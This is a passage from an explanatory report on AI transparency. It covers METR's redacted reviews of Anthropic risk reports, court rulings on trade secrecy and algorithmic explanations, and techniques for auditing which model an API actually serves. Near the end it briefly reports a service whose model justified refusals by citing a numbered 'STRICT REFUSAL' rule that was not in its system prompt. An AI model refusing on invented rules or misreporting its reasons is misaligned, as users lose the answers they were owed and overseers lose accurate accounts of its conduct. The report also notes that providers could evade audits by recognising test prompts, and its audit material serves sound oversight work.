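Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a leading company trains its models could well help others catch up. But a company could give the same reason and make the same redactions whether it was worried about a dangerous race or protecting its lead, so a reader can't tell from the label how much weight each motive had.

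Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that all the redacted evidence supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He also wants Congress to subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

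### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned a report from August. METR had read the private version of that report. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

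*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

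The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Readers could not have learned this from a label such as "trade secret" on the missing passage. They needed someone who had read both versions to tell them that the public one was misleading.

METR could do that because of the terms it had agreed, and those terms varied within a few weeks.

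| Document | What Anthropic could do to the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October | Veto it or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Review and edit it | Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it |

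The first of these documents is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers disclosed that they made some minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Anthropic also had a veto, which is a strong power because the public might never have known that a review existed if Anthropic had used it.

The summary of 9 November is the hardest of the three to judge. METR (2026) drafted it, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text for the model's system card. Anthropic may have changed nothing important, but edits, unlike redactions, leave no visible mark, so a reader can't tell which sentences the company softened, if any.

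### A checklist for judging a redaction

METR's four criteria were written for someone who has seen the full text. A reader who hasn't can still ask most of these questions:

- Does the document mark every gap, or only the ones the company chose to call redactions? Summaries of unpublished tests are a sign that more is missing.
- Does the note describe the missing information? "A figure for the filter's miss rate" is useful, while "confidential material" could be anything.
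- Does the stated reason fit that kind of information? Public safety is a good reason to hide a way around a filter and a poor one to hide how many staff work on safety.
- Do the conclusions depend on the missing part? They hardly did in the Opus 4.6 report, but they did in the November assessment.
- Who has read the full text, who chose that reader, and who paid?
- Could the reader object in public, and could the company edit or block the objection?
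- Would a smaller cut have been enough? In its November assessment METR called one unreleased model "Model 3 Early", so readers could follow it through the text without knowing its name.
- Does the secrecy end when the reason does? Four days later, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR disclosed that this was the model.

A bad answer to one question doesn't prove that a company is hiding something embarrassing. But if the conclusions depend on the missing part and nobody outside the company has read it, the reader has only the company's assurance and should trust the conclusions about as much as she trusts that assurance.

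### When the stated reason is false

A company could answer all these questions well and still be lying. An outside evaluator depends on what the company shows it, and after its first review of this kind, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them. The company's own staff are the people most likely to know that a stated reason is false.

Katyal argues that whistleblower protection can counterbalance trade secrecy, particularly when legislators are slow to act. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political adverts. His account led to federal inquiries, but he risked being sued for breaking his confidentiality agreements.

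SB 53 removes part of that risk for some employees of frontier developers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the breach occurred. A redaction must be necessary for one of the permitted purposes, so an employee could report her company for blacking out a test result in its transparency report just because the result was embarrassing. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

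The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the router may fall outside it, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect her. The protection also doesn't cover going to a newspaper. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

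Outside evaluators may have the same access as employees, but they have less legal protection because SB 53's whistleblower section probably doesn't apply to them. They could rely on the federal protection for reporting a suspected violation in confidence, but it covers only claims under trade secret law, so an evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement might still be sued for breach of contract.

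## Settling a dispute over a trade secret

An outsider who can't get information from an evaluator or an employee can ask a court to order its disclosure. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, somebody has to decide whether it must be disclosed. Since 2025, courts in Luxembourg, Madrid and California have ruled on such disputes, and they set different limits on what may stay secret. Many of the same arguments would arise in a dispute over a chatbot's answer to a particular user, though none of these cases involved such an answer.

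### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as unable to afford it. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it showed her, however, suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything more.

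The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the law. Dun & Bradstreet still told CK nothing new, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

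The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges compared translations of the GDPR and found that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish. They treated these meanings as complementary. They held that a person in CK's position is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which data the company used, and enough of the reasons to contest the result.

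An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK much more, including the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step can satisfy the GDPR by itself, because most people couldn't understand their own case from it. It also quoted official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

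An invented example shows why a formula isn't enough. Suppose a company accepts anyone who scores at least 500, and calculates the score like this:

```
score = 300 + 4 × age value + 6 × address value
```

CK could read this and still not know what value the company had given her street. If her age value was 20 and her address value 15, she scored 470. With an address value of 20, she would have scored 500 and got the contract. The company could tell her that it would have accepted her at an address in the next district. The judges suggested that it could be sufficient to explain how far different data would have changed the result. CK would then learn what had counted against her without the company revealing more than very little about the formula to a competitor.

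Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks technical explanations often fail the people who receive them. A 55-year-old applicant might learn that a bank would have approved her at 50, but she can't change her age. She could use the explanation as evidence of age discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the law allowed the bank to count her age against her. Górski would interpret the right to an explanation more broadly, so that the company also has to give a legal justification for its decision.

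### How a judge examines a secret

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's and decides how much she may see. The authority or court can grant her full or partial access, but the company's interests shouldn't lead to a refusal of all information. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this out, because a country can't decide in advance how every such conflict should end.

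This procedure takes the decision away from the company without giving the secret to everyone who asks. Data protection authorities are suited to the work because the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need and binds their staff to secrecy. They can also compare the explanation with the actual calculation. This check mattered in Vienna, where the court had seen clear signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK was untrue. If the company used one score for the phone contract and showed her another, it has to explain the difference.

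But it's hard to argue about a document that only the judge has read. The Vienna court asked what rights CK would have then, and the ruling doesn't list any. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets judges restrict the documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The ruling quotes that rule but doesn't extend it to people like CK. The ruling also left the Vienna court to decide what she would receive, more than five years after she had first won.

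The right wouldn't help the tenant who asked a chatbot about her lease, because advice about subletting isn't a decision about her. It might help a customer of the electricity company whose chatbot refuses payment plans, if no employee took part in the decision and the refusal affected the customer seriously enough.

### The program behind Spain's electricity discount

In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, asked the government for information about BOSCO, the program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio wanted to check the whole system. Electricity suppliers enter an applicant's details into BOSCO and have to follow the result. If BOSCO rejects an applicant, it gives no reason.

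Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release a technical description and test results, but not the source code. The government handed over a document describing what BOSCO does and another showing how it should treat typical applicants. Two courts considered this enough. Civio disagreed, because it had found that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for consent that the rules didn't require. Without the code, Civio couldn't tell whether there were more errors. Its *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls the government's reliance on intellectual property "an excuse".

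Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025, nearly seven years after the request. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) orders the government to hand over the source code. The government had relied on copyright and security, not trade secrecy, so the ruling doesn't settle how a Spanish court would treat a company's trade secret. Its reasoning is still useful because the judges had to weigh an owner's rights against the public's need to check a system.

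They accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, as Civio had conceded at the hearing. But Spanish law allows a public body to withhold information only if doing so is justified and proportionate. Copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their costs. That purpose carried much less weight here because the state had written the program itself, under electricity law and for a public purpose, and wasn't mainly trying to compete in a market.

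Civio's need to know was also stronger because BOSCO is used to exercise public power. BOSCO turns legal rules into computer instructions, so the reasons for each decision are in the code. A mistake in the code affects every applicant in the same situation, and the discount is meant to protect these people from energy poverty. The Tribunal Supremo noted that no independent authority was checking such programs. Civio couldn't tell from a description of how BOSCO should work whether the code followed the law.

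The government's security argument was more serious. One of its technical experts had warned that an attacker could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach databases with details of applicants' income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. The judges didn't dispute this, but since the risk applies to all software, treating it as decisive would stop anyone from ever getting the code of a public program. They thought the government hadn't described the particular risks in BOSCO well enough. They also pointed out that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

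The ruling suggests conditions that could reduce the risk to the state's copyright, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality. The final order doesn't impose any of them. A foundation bound by confidentiality could still report that the code treats widows wrongly, but other programmers couldn't check its findings.

Applying this ruling to AI services raises two difficulties. First, a programmer can compare BOSCO's fixed rules with the regulations line by line, but can learn little from a chatbot's source code about why its model gave a particular answer. Second, when a public body buys its system from a company, the company has a commercial interest that the Spanish state lacked. The judges' arguments about public power would still apply, but a court would also have to weigh them against that interest.

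### xAI's case against California

xAI objects to publishing far less than source code. AB 2013, the California law on training data, requires developers to post a high-level summary covering 12 topics. These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether it contains personal information, and whether intellectual property rights protect any of it. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025, shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

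IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the arguments behind them:

- **Compelled speech:** California is forcing xAI to speak about how it builds Grok, which the company says violates the First Amendment.
- **Taking of property:** A trade secret loses its value once it is public, so forcing xAI to reveal one would amount to an unconstitutional taking.
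- **Vagueness:** The law doesn't make clear enough what a developer has to publish.

The first claim depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which calls for an easier test. The state says the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from.

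California argues that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. A detailed list might do that, but a competitor could probably learn little from the summary xAI has already posted, which names only broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties.

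The main disagreement is about how much detail California could demand later. The law requires a "high-level" summary but leaves the 12 topics open-ended. xAI's secrets are fairly safe if a few general sentences are enough, but if the state can insist on more, the summary becomes more useful both to artists who want to trace their work and to xAI's competitors.

In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one xAI wanted. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He did find "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure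 law* (2026), but the company had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused his own proceedings until the appeal is over. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so whichever side wins, the constitutional questions will remain open.

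A broad ruling for xAI would also give providers an argument against laws that require records of individual answers, but customers could still ask for the same facts in a contract.

### An older ruling for secrecy

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a company to keep its method secret even though a defendant's freedom was at stake. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer treated how the program weighted different factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program calculated it.

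The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used for the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its method.

Loomis could have found a wrong date in his criminal record, but he could not have told whether a factor counted too heavily. Under the European ruling, CK has separate rights to check that her data is correct and to learn how the company used it.

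### Who had to prove what

| Case | Who was affected | What someone sought | Who sees the secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | A woman refused a phone contract | An explanation of her credit score | A court or data protection authority, which decides what she may see | She has a right to an intelligible explanation, and the Vienna court decides the details |
| BOSCO | Applicants for an electricity discount | The program's source code | Civio | The government must hand over the code |
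| xAI v. Bonta | People whose work or data may be in training sets, and users comparing models | A public summary of training data | The public sees a summary, but no detailed list | The law stays in force during the appeal |
| Loomis | A man awaiting sentence | The weights behind a risk score | Nobody outside the company | The sentence stood, and later reports had to carry warnings |

These results depend much more on who had to justify their position than on how serious the decision was. Loomis had the most to lose and learned the least about the method, while CK won a right to an explanation in a dispute over €10 a month. In Spain the government had to show that secrecy was proportionate, and it didn't. Loomis had to show that secrecy made his sentence unfair. xAI has to show that it is likely to defeat a law the legislature has already passed, which is difficult while it describes its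 secrets only in general terms.

The error figures that Cofone and Strandburg want disclosed would have shown Loomis how often COMPAS was wrong, and for whom, without revealing the weights. If those figures had looked suspicious, the developer would then have had to justify its secrecy.

Inspection by a judge or an authority is probably the best model for disputes about AI services, because it works even when a secret is both genuine and relevant to the dispute. BOSCO's all-or-nothing result suits a program the state wrote for itself, but would be harsh for a company's safety classifier, because attackers could practise on it once it was disclosed. The main drawback of inspection is that courts are slow and need expert help.

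### What a record could have settled earlier

Dun & Bradstreet could have avoided much of the dispute with CK by keeping a record of her credit check and showing her most of it. The record would have needed five entries:

- the score it sent to the phone company, and the date
- the version of the formula it used
- the personal data it used, with the value for each factor
- the lowest score the phone company would accept
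- the smallest realistic change that would have reversed the result

She could have seen on the first day that the score behind the refusal wasn't the one Dun & Bradstreet later showed her. The company might reasonably have withheld the values, since someone who collected many of them could work out the formula, but it could still have given her the rest.

The most useful thing for BOSCO to record would have been the rule that each applicant failed. A widow who saw "income above the limit" when her income was below it could have complained at once, and a count of refusals by rule and type of household might have revealed the pattern to officials. The reason should go to the applicant and not to her electricity supplier, which does not need to know her income or whether she is a victim of violence. Such records would have exposed errors that had already affected someone, but Civio would still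 have needed the code to look for errors that nobody had yet noticed.

A record would have made less difference in the other two cases. xAI could write its summary more easily if it had logged the source and date of each dataset, but it objects to publishing those facts. Loomis could already see the data that went into his score. He wanted the weights, which a record of one calculation would not necessarily contain.

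A business customer can prepare for such a dispute when it signs the contract. The contract could name an independent expert who may inspect whatever the provider won't show the customer, set a deadline for the inspection, and require the provider to keep the relevant records until the inspection is over. The customer would then have something like the European procedure without first spending years in court.

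## Checking that the record is true

A contract can require a provider to keep its records, but it can't guarantee that they are true. A digital signature on a route receipt shows who issued the receipt and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the provider filled it in honestly.

Outsiders can check a record without seeing everything behind it. They can compare the provider's documents with each other, test its answers, ask for a technical proof, or send an inspector.

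### Following the paper trail

Suppose a hospital chooses a model because its system card reports good results on medical safety. The hospital then needs to know that the model it reaches through the API is the one in the card. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether public documents let an outsider make that link. It covers 13 providers, of which seven develop models and six host them. To pass, a provider's documents had to do three things:

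- identify the exact version that the provider tested
- give customers a way to see, through the API, which version served a request
- explain when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits earlier safety claims

None of the 13 passed. The researchers also ran four small probes of live services. One looked at answers that steer the user away from a dangerous subject without refusing. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests). A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated prompts over 30 days at settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the host, the language and the date. The researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from new weights, a filter or the host's settings, because no public information linked the services to a tested version.

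*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reached a similar result with nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offer dated or numbered model names, and seven publish safety figures, but no outsider can match the figures to those names with certainty. For example, the system card for GPT-5 reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic came closest to allowing a match because it names the fixed version it tested. But some dangerous-capability figures in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. One person did the study's scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

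The host Replicate does better by labeling each deployment with a hash, a short code that is computed from the deployment's contents and changes if any of them change. An evaluator can write down the hash and request the same deployment a year later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that other companies could do the same. A hash is a much better label than a name, but a customer who can't compute it herself still has to trust Replicate to run the files it identifies.

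Following the paper trail takes only the time needed to read it. It can reveal a missing link or a contradiction, but it can't catch a provider whose false statements are consistent with each other.

### When testers don't know which model answered

Independent testers had a related problem with Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a test question, Claude Opus 4.8 might answer it instead, so a score for "Fable" could include answers from both models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the different ways testers handled this.

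The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% and came second with Opus's answers included, but scored 55.56% and came 94th with every refusal counted as a failure. The company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only that figure would have missed the problem.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported the two models' work separately. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the service had diverted responses to Opus, and 22.0% overall. All three figures can be correct. A company considering the service needs the overall rate, because its staff would get the same mixture of models. A researcher studying what Fable itself can do has to exclude Opus's answers.

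The tester has to know which model produced each answer. When Claude Code switched from Fable to Opus, it recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the text, so anyone who saved only the text would have credited Opus's work to Fable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built this record-keeping into its evaluation software, Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect logs both the model the tester requested and the model that answered, even on later turns that carry no handoff marker. By default, a refusal usually scores zero, like a wrong answer, but a tester can set Inspect to report an error instead.

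Inspect takes these facts from Anthropic's responses. This prevents honest mistakes by testers, but if a response gave a false model name, Inspect would copy it into the log.

### A statistical test from outside

A tester can check for a false model name by comparing the service's answers with answers from a copy of the named model that she runs herself. The two sets will differ a little even if the provider is honest, because models generate words partly at random. She can use a two-sample test to check whether they differ more than chance would explain.

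Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced such a test for AI services, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

```
MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]
```

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got good results with a k that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the same model produced both sets, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

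Suppose the housing charity asks each model four times how a tenant can find out whether she may sublet, and requests a three-word answer each time.

| Reference copy | Service |
|---|---|
| Ask your landlord | Check the lease |
| Ask your agent | Check the contract |
| Ask your solicitor | Check the agreement |
| Ask your council | Check the rules |

If each word is one token, any two answers in the same column match in two positions, and answers from different columns never match. The result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0 = 4.

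To judge whether 4 is large, the charity repeats the calculation for all 70 ways of splitting the eight answers into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the two groups swapped give 4, and the rest give 0.5 or less. If one model had written all eight answers, a result this large would turn up in only 2 of 70 cases, or about 3%. That is below the usual limit of 5%, so the charity has reason to think that the service runs something else.

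Suppose the provider uses the real model for one request in four, and one answer changes from "Check the rules" to "Ask your landlord". The average similarity within the service's column falls to 1, and the average between the columns rises to 9/16. The result is 2 + 1 − 2 × 9/16 = 1.875. Ten of the 70 groupings (14%) give a result at least that large, so the charity can no longer rule out chance. It would need more answers to catch a provider that cheats only part of the time.

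Gao and colleagues used 20 to 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each. In simulations, their test had a median 77.4% chance of catching changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with Meta's own version. They found that 11 endpoints gave different answers from Meta's version. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the code is public, so anyone can rerun the test.

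A host can fail the test without committing fraud, for example because it compressed the weights to save memory or made a mistake in its settings. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such changes, so customers of the other seven had no explanation for a difference.

### What the tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a dishonest provider could weaken these tests by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model. A tester can reduce this risk by using prompts from her own work. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because a line in the system prompt can make it give another name. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its compressed version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are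 stronger evidence, but several providers, including Anthropic, didn't reveal them when the researchers checked in March 2025.

A test must also allow for honest hosts that choose different levels of randomness or add their own system prompts, or it will wrongly flag them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on the fact that such settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method scores how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model, corrects for any shift in the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out.

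When a substitute model gave one answer in ten, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting it with 200 requests in 13 of 16 set-ups. The API fees for an audit stayed below 16 cents, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing at this substitution rate once the researchers had calibrated them for the same honest variation. But even with 400 requests, API-TAIL never detected the previous release of one Qwen model, as served by its developer at default settings. This matters because a provider might use an older version of the same model to save money, or a moving alias might leave one behind.

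These methods need a reference copy, which nobody outside the company has for a closed model such as Claude, but a customer who buys through a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference instead. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It caught all 155 substitutions in its trials and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest controls. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers with the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of traffic that a reseller sends to another model.

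A customer who buys directly from the developer has less evidence. She can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change but can't show that last month's model was the right one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using summaries of the model's reasoning as evidence, because they are available even when the weights are not, but this check depends on text the provider supplies.

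The provider's terms can also hinder checking. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in words broad enough to discourage benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test services in good faith for research or oversight.

### Counting tokens nobody can see

A customer who can see the text can check a bill more easily than a model's identity. She can recount the tokens in an answer with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and OpenAI publishes one. Anthropic offers a counting service for input, but Anthropic still does the counting.

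Reasoning models also produce tokens that customers pay for but can't see. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of these tokens in each response, as `reasoning_tokens` and `thinking_tokens`, but customers can't check the number by counting because the tokens are hidden. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a way to estimate the number from the question and the answer, so that an auditor can investigate bills that are far from the estimate. The auditor has to allow a wide margin, because the same question can take a model 500 tokens one day and 3,000 the next. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider can mislead billing audits that rely on the provider's own evidence, and concluded that auditors need evidence the provider doesn't control.

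A provider can inflate a bill even when the token count is correct. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could add an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can". The model would really produce the extra tokens, and the customer would pay for them whether or not the answer improved. To catch this, someone would have to compare how long the reasoning is with and without the instruction, or read the system prompt.

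Bills get more complicated when an AI agent makes many calls through a broker that chooses among providers. The broker might bill one call twice and omit another, and the total could still look right. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) have both sides sign every handoff. An auditor then matches each call a provider accepted to exactly one receipt. The signed records specify the model, endpoint, counting rules and price-list version, so they are much like Schmalbach's receipt.

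In tests with five models, signing added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and throughput ranged from 94.4% to 107.4% of normal. The signatures show only that the companies agreed on a number, so Du and colleagues rely on secure hardware or cryptographic proof to show that the number matches what the model did. Their audit can't find a call if nobody kept evidence of it.

### Signed reports from secure hardware

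Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the owner of the machine can't read or change. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. The chip can also issue a signed report of what it is running, which they call attestation. It works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program and its settings and signs it together with the number.
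3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved one.

The customer sees only the hash, so the provider can keep its weights and code secret. But she can't tell from the hash whether the program does what the provider claims, so an auditor has to examine the program first and approve its hash. The auditor does this once for each version, and the hardware then confirms that each answer came from the approved program.

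The slowdown from confidential computing has become small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1% to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 chips, though software with standard settings lost 30% to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in selling this protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's older H100 leaves its main memory and the links between chips unprotected, and that the next generation encrypts both.

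Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area. A router outside that area can send a request to another machine before it reaches the chip, and a filter outside can change the answer afterwards. To get a trustworthy entry for fallback or safety, the provider would have to run the router or filter inside as well. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Proving the calculation

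With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then send an answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a model to save money. A customer could detect this because the substitute couldn't produce a valid proof. The main obstacle is the computational overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives as 70 to 95 times the normal computation.

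In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a rival system and compares the two. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it specifies what each proof covers.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the tests | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Three Qwen models, about 30 billion weights each |
| Overhead | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
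| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers | One token by default | Every token, the random choices and the stopping point |

The last row matters for a route receipt. If a provider cuts an answer short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter answer, so a false "complete" in the receipt would go unnoticed. Sable would catch it, but each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He recommends Sable for open models and for auditors. FlashProve is limited to 688,127 batches of proofs per commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a later design for commercial APIs, needs no such limit because it uses fresh random masking for every proof.

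Both systems work only with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model and serve the converted version. Sable's conversion of one Qwen model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. A provider that proves its answers is therefore selling a slightly different model, and should run its safety tests on the converted version.

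Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B. Sable needs 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens from a model more than four times as large. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes only milliseconds because the provider opens only one path through the network. But the customer receives the weights along that path, which a closed provider may not accept. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports another lightweight method that added about 1% to the time Llama 2 13B took to answer.

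A customer can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose a provider uses the wrong model for 1% of requests. If the customer checks 300 random answers, the chance that at least one came from the wrong model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 300 would cost about $19. The provider must not know in advance which answers the customer will pick. Du and colleagues ensure this by having the provider commit to the details of each calculation in the receipt and produce the proof only if an auditor asks. In their test with eight calls, this cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to less than a hundredth of a second.

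These proofs show which model produced an answer. They don't cover the region, the capacity tier, or a filter that changed the answer afterwards.

### Letting an inspector in

Somebody has to look inside the service to check the remaining entries. Safety actions are the clearest case, because a customer can't rely on the model's own account of them. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a service that explained about one refusal in ten by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt. The customer couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer had supplied it, but an inspector with access to the classifier's log could.

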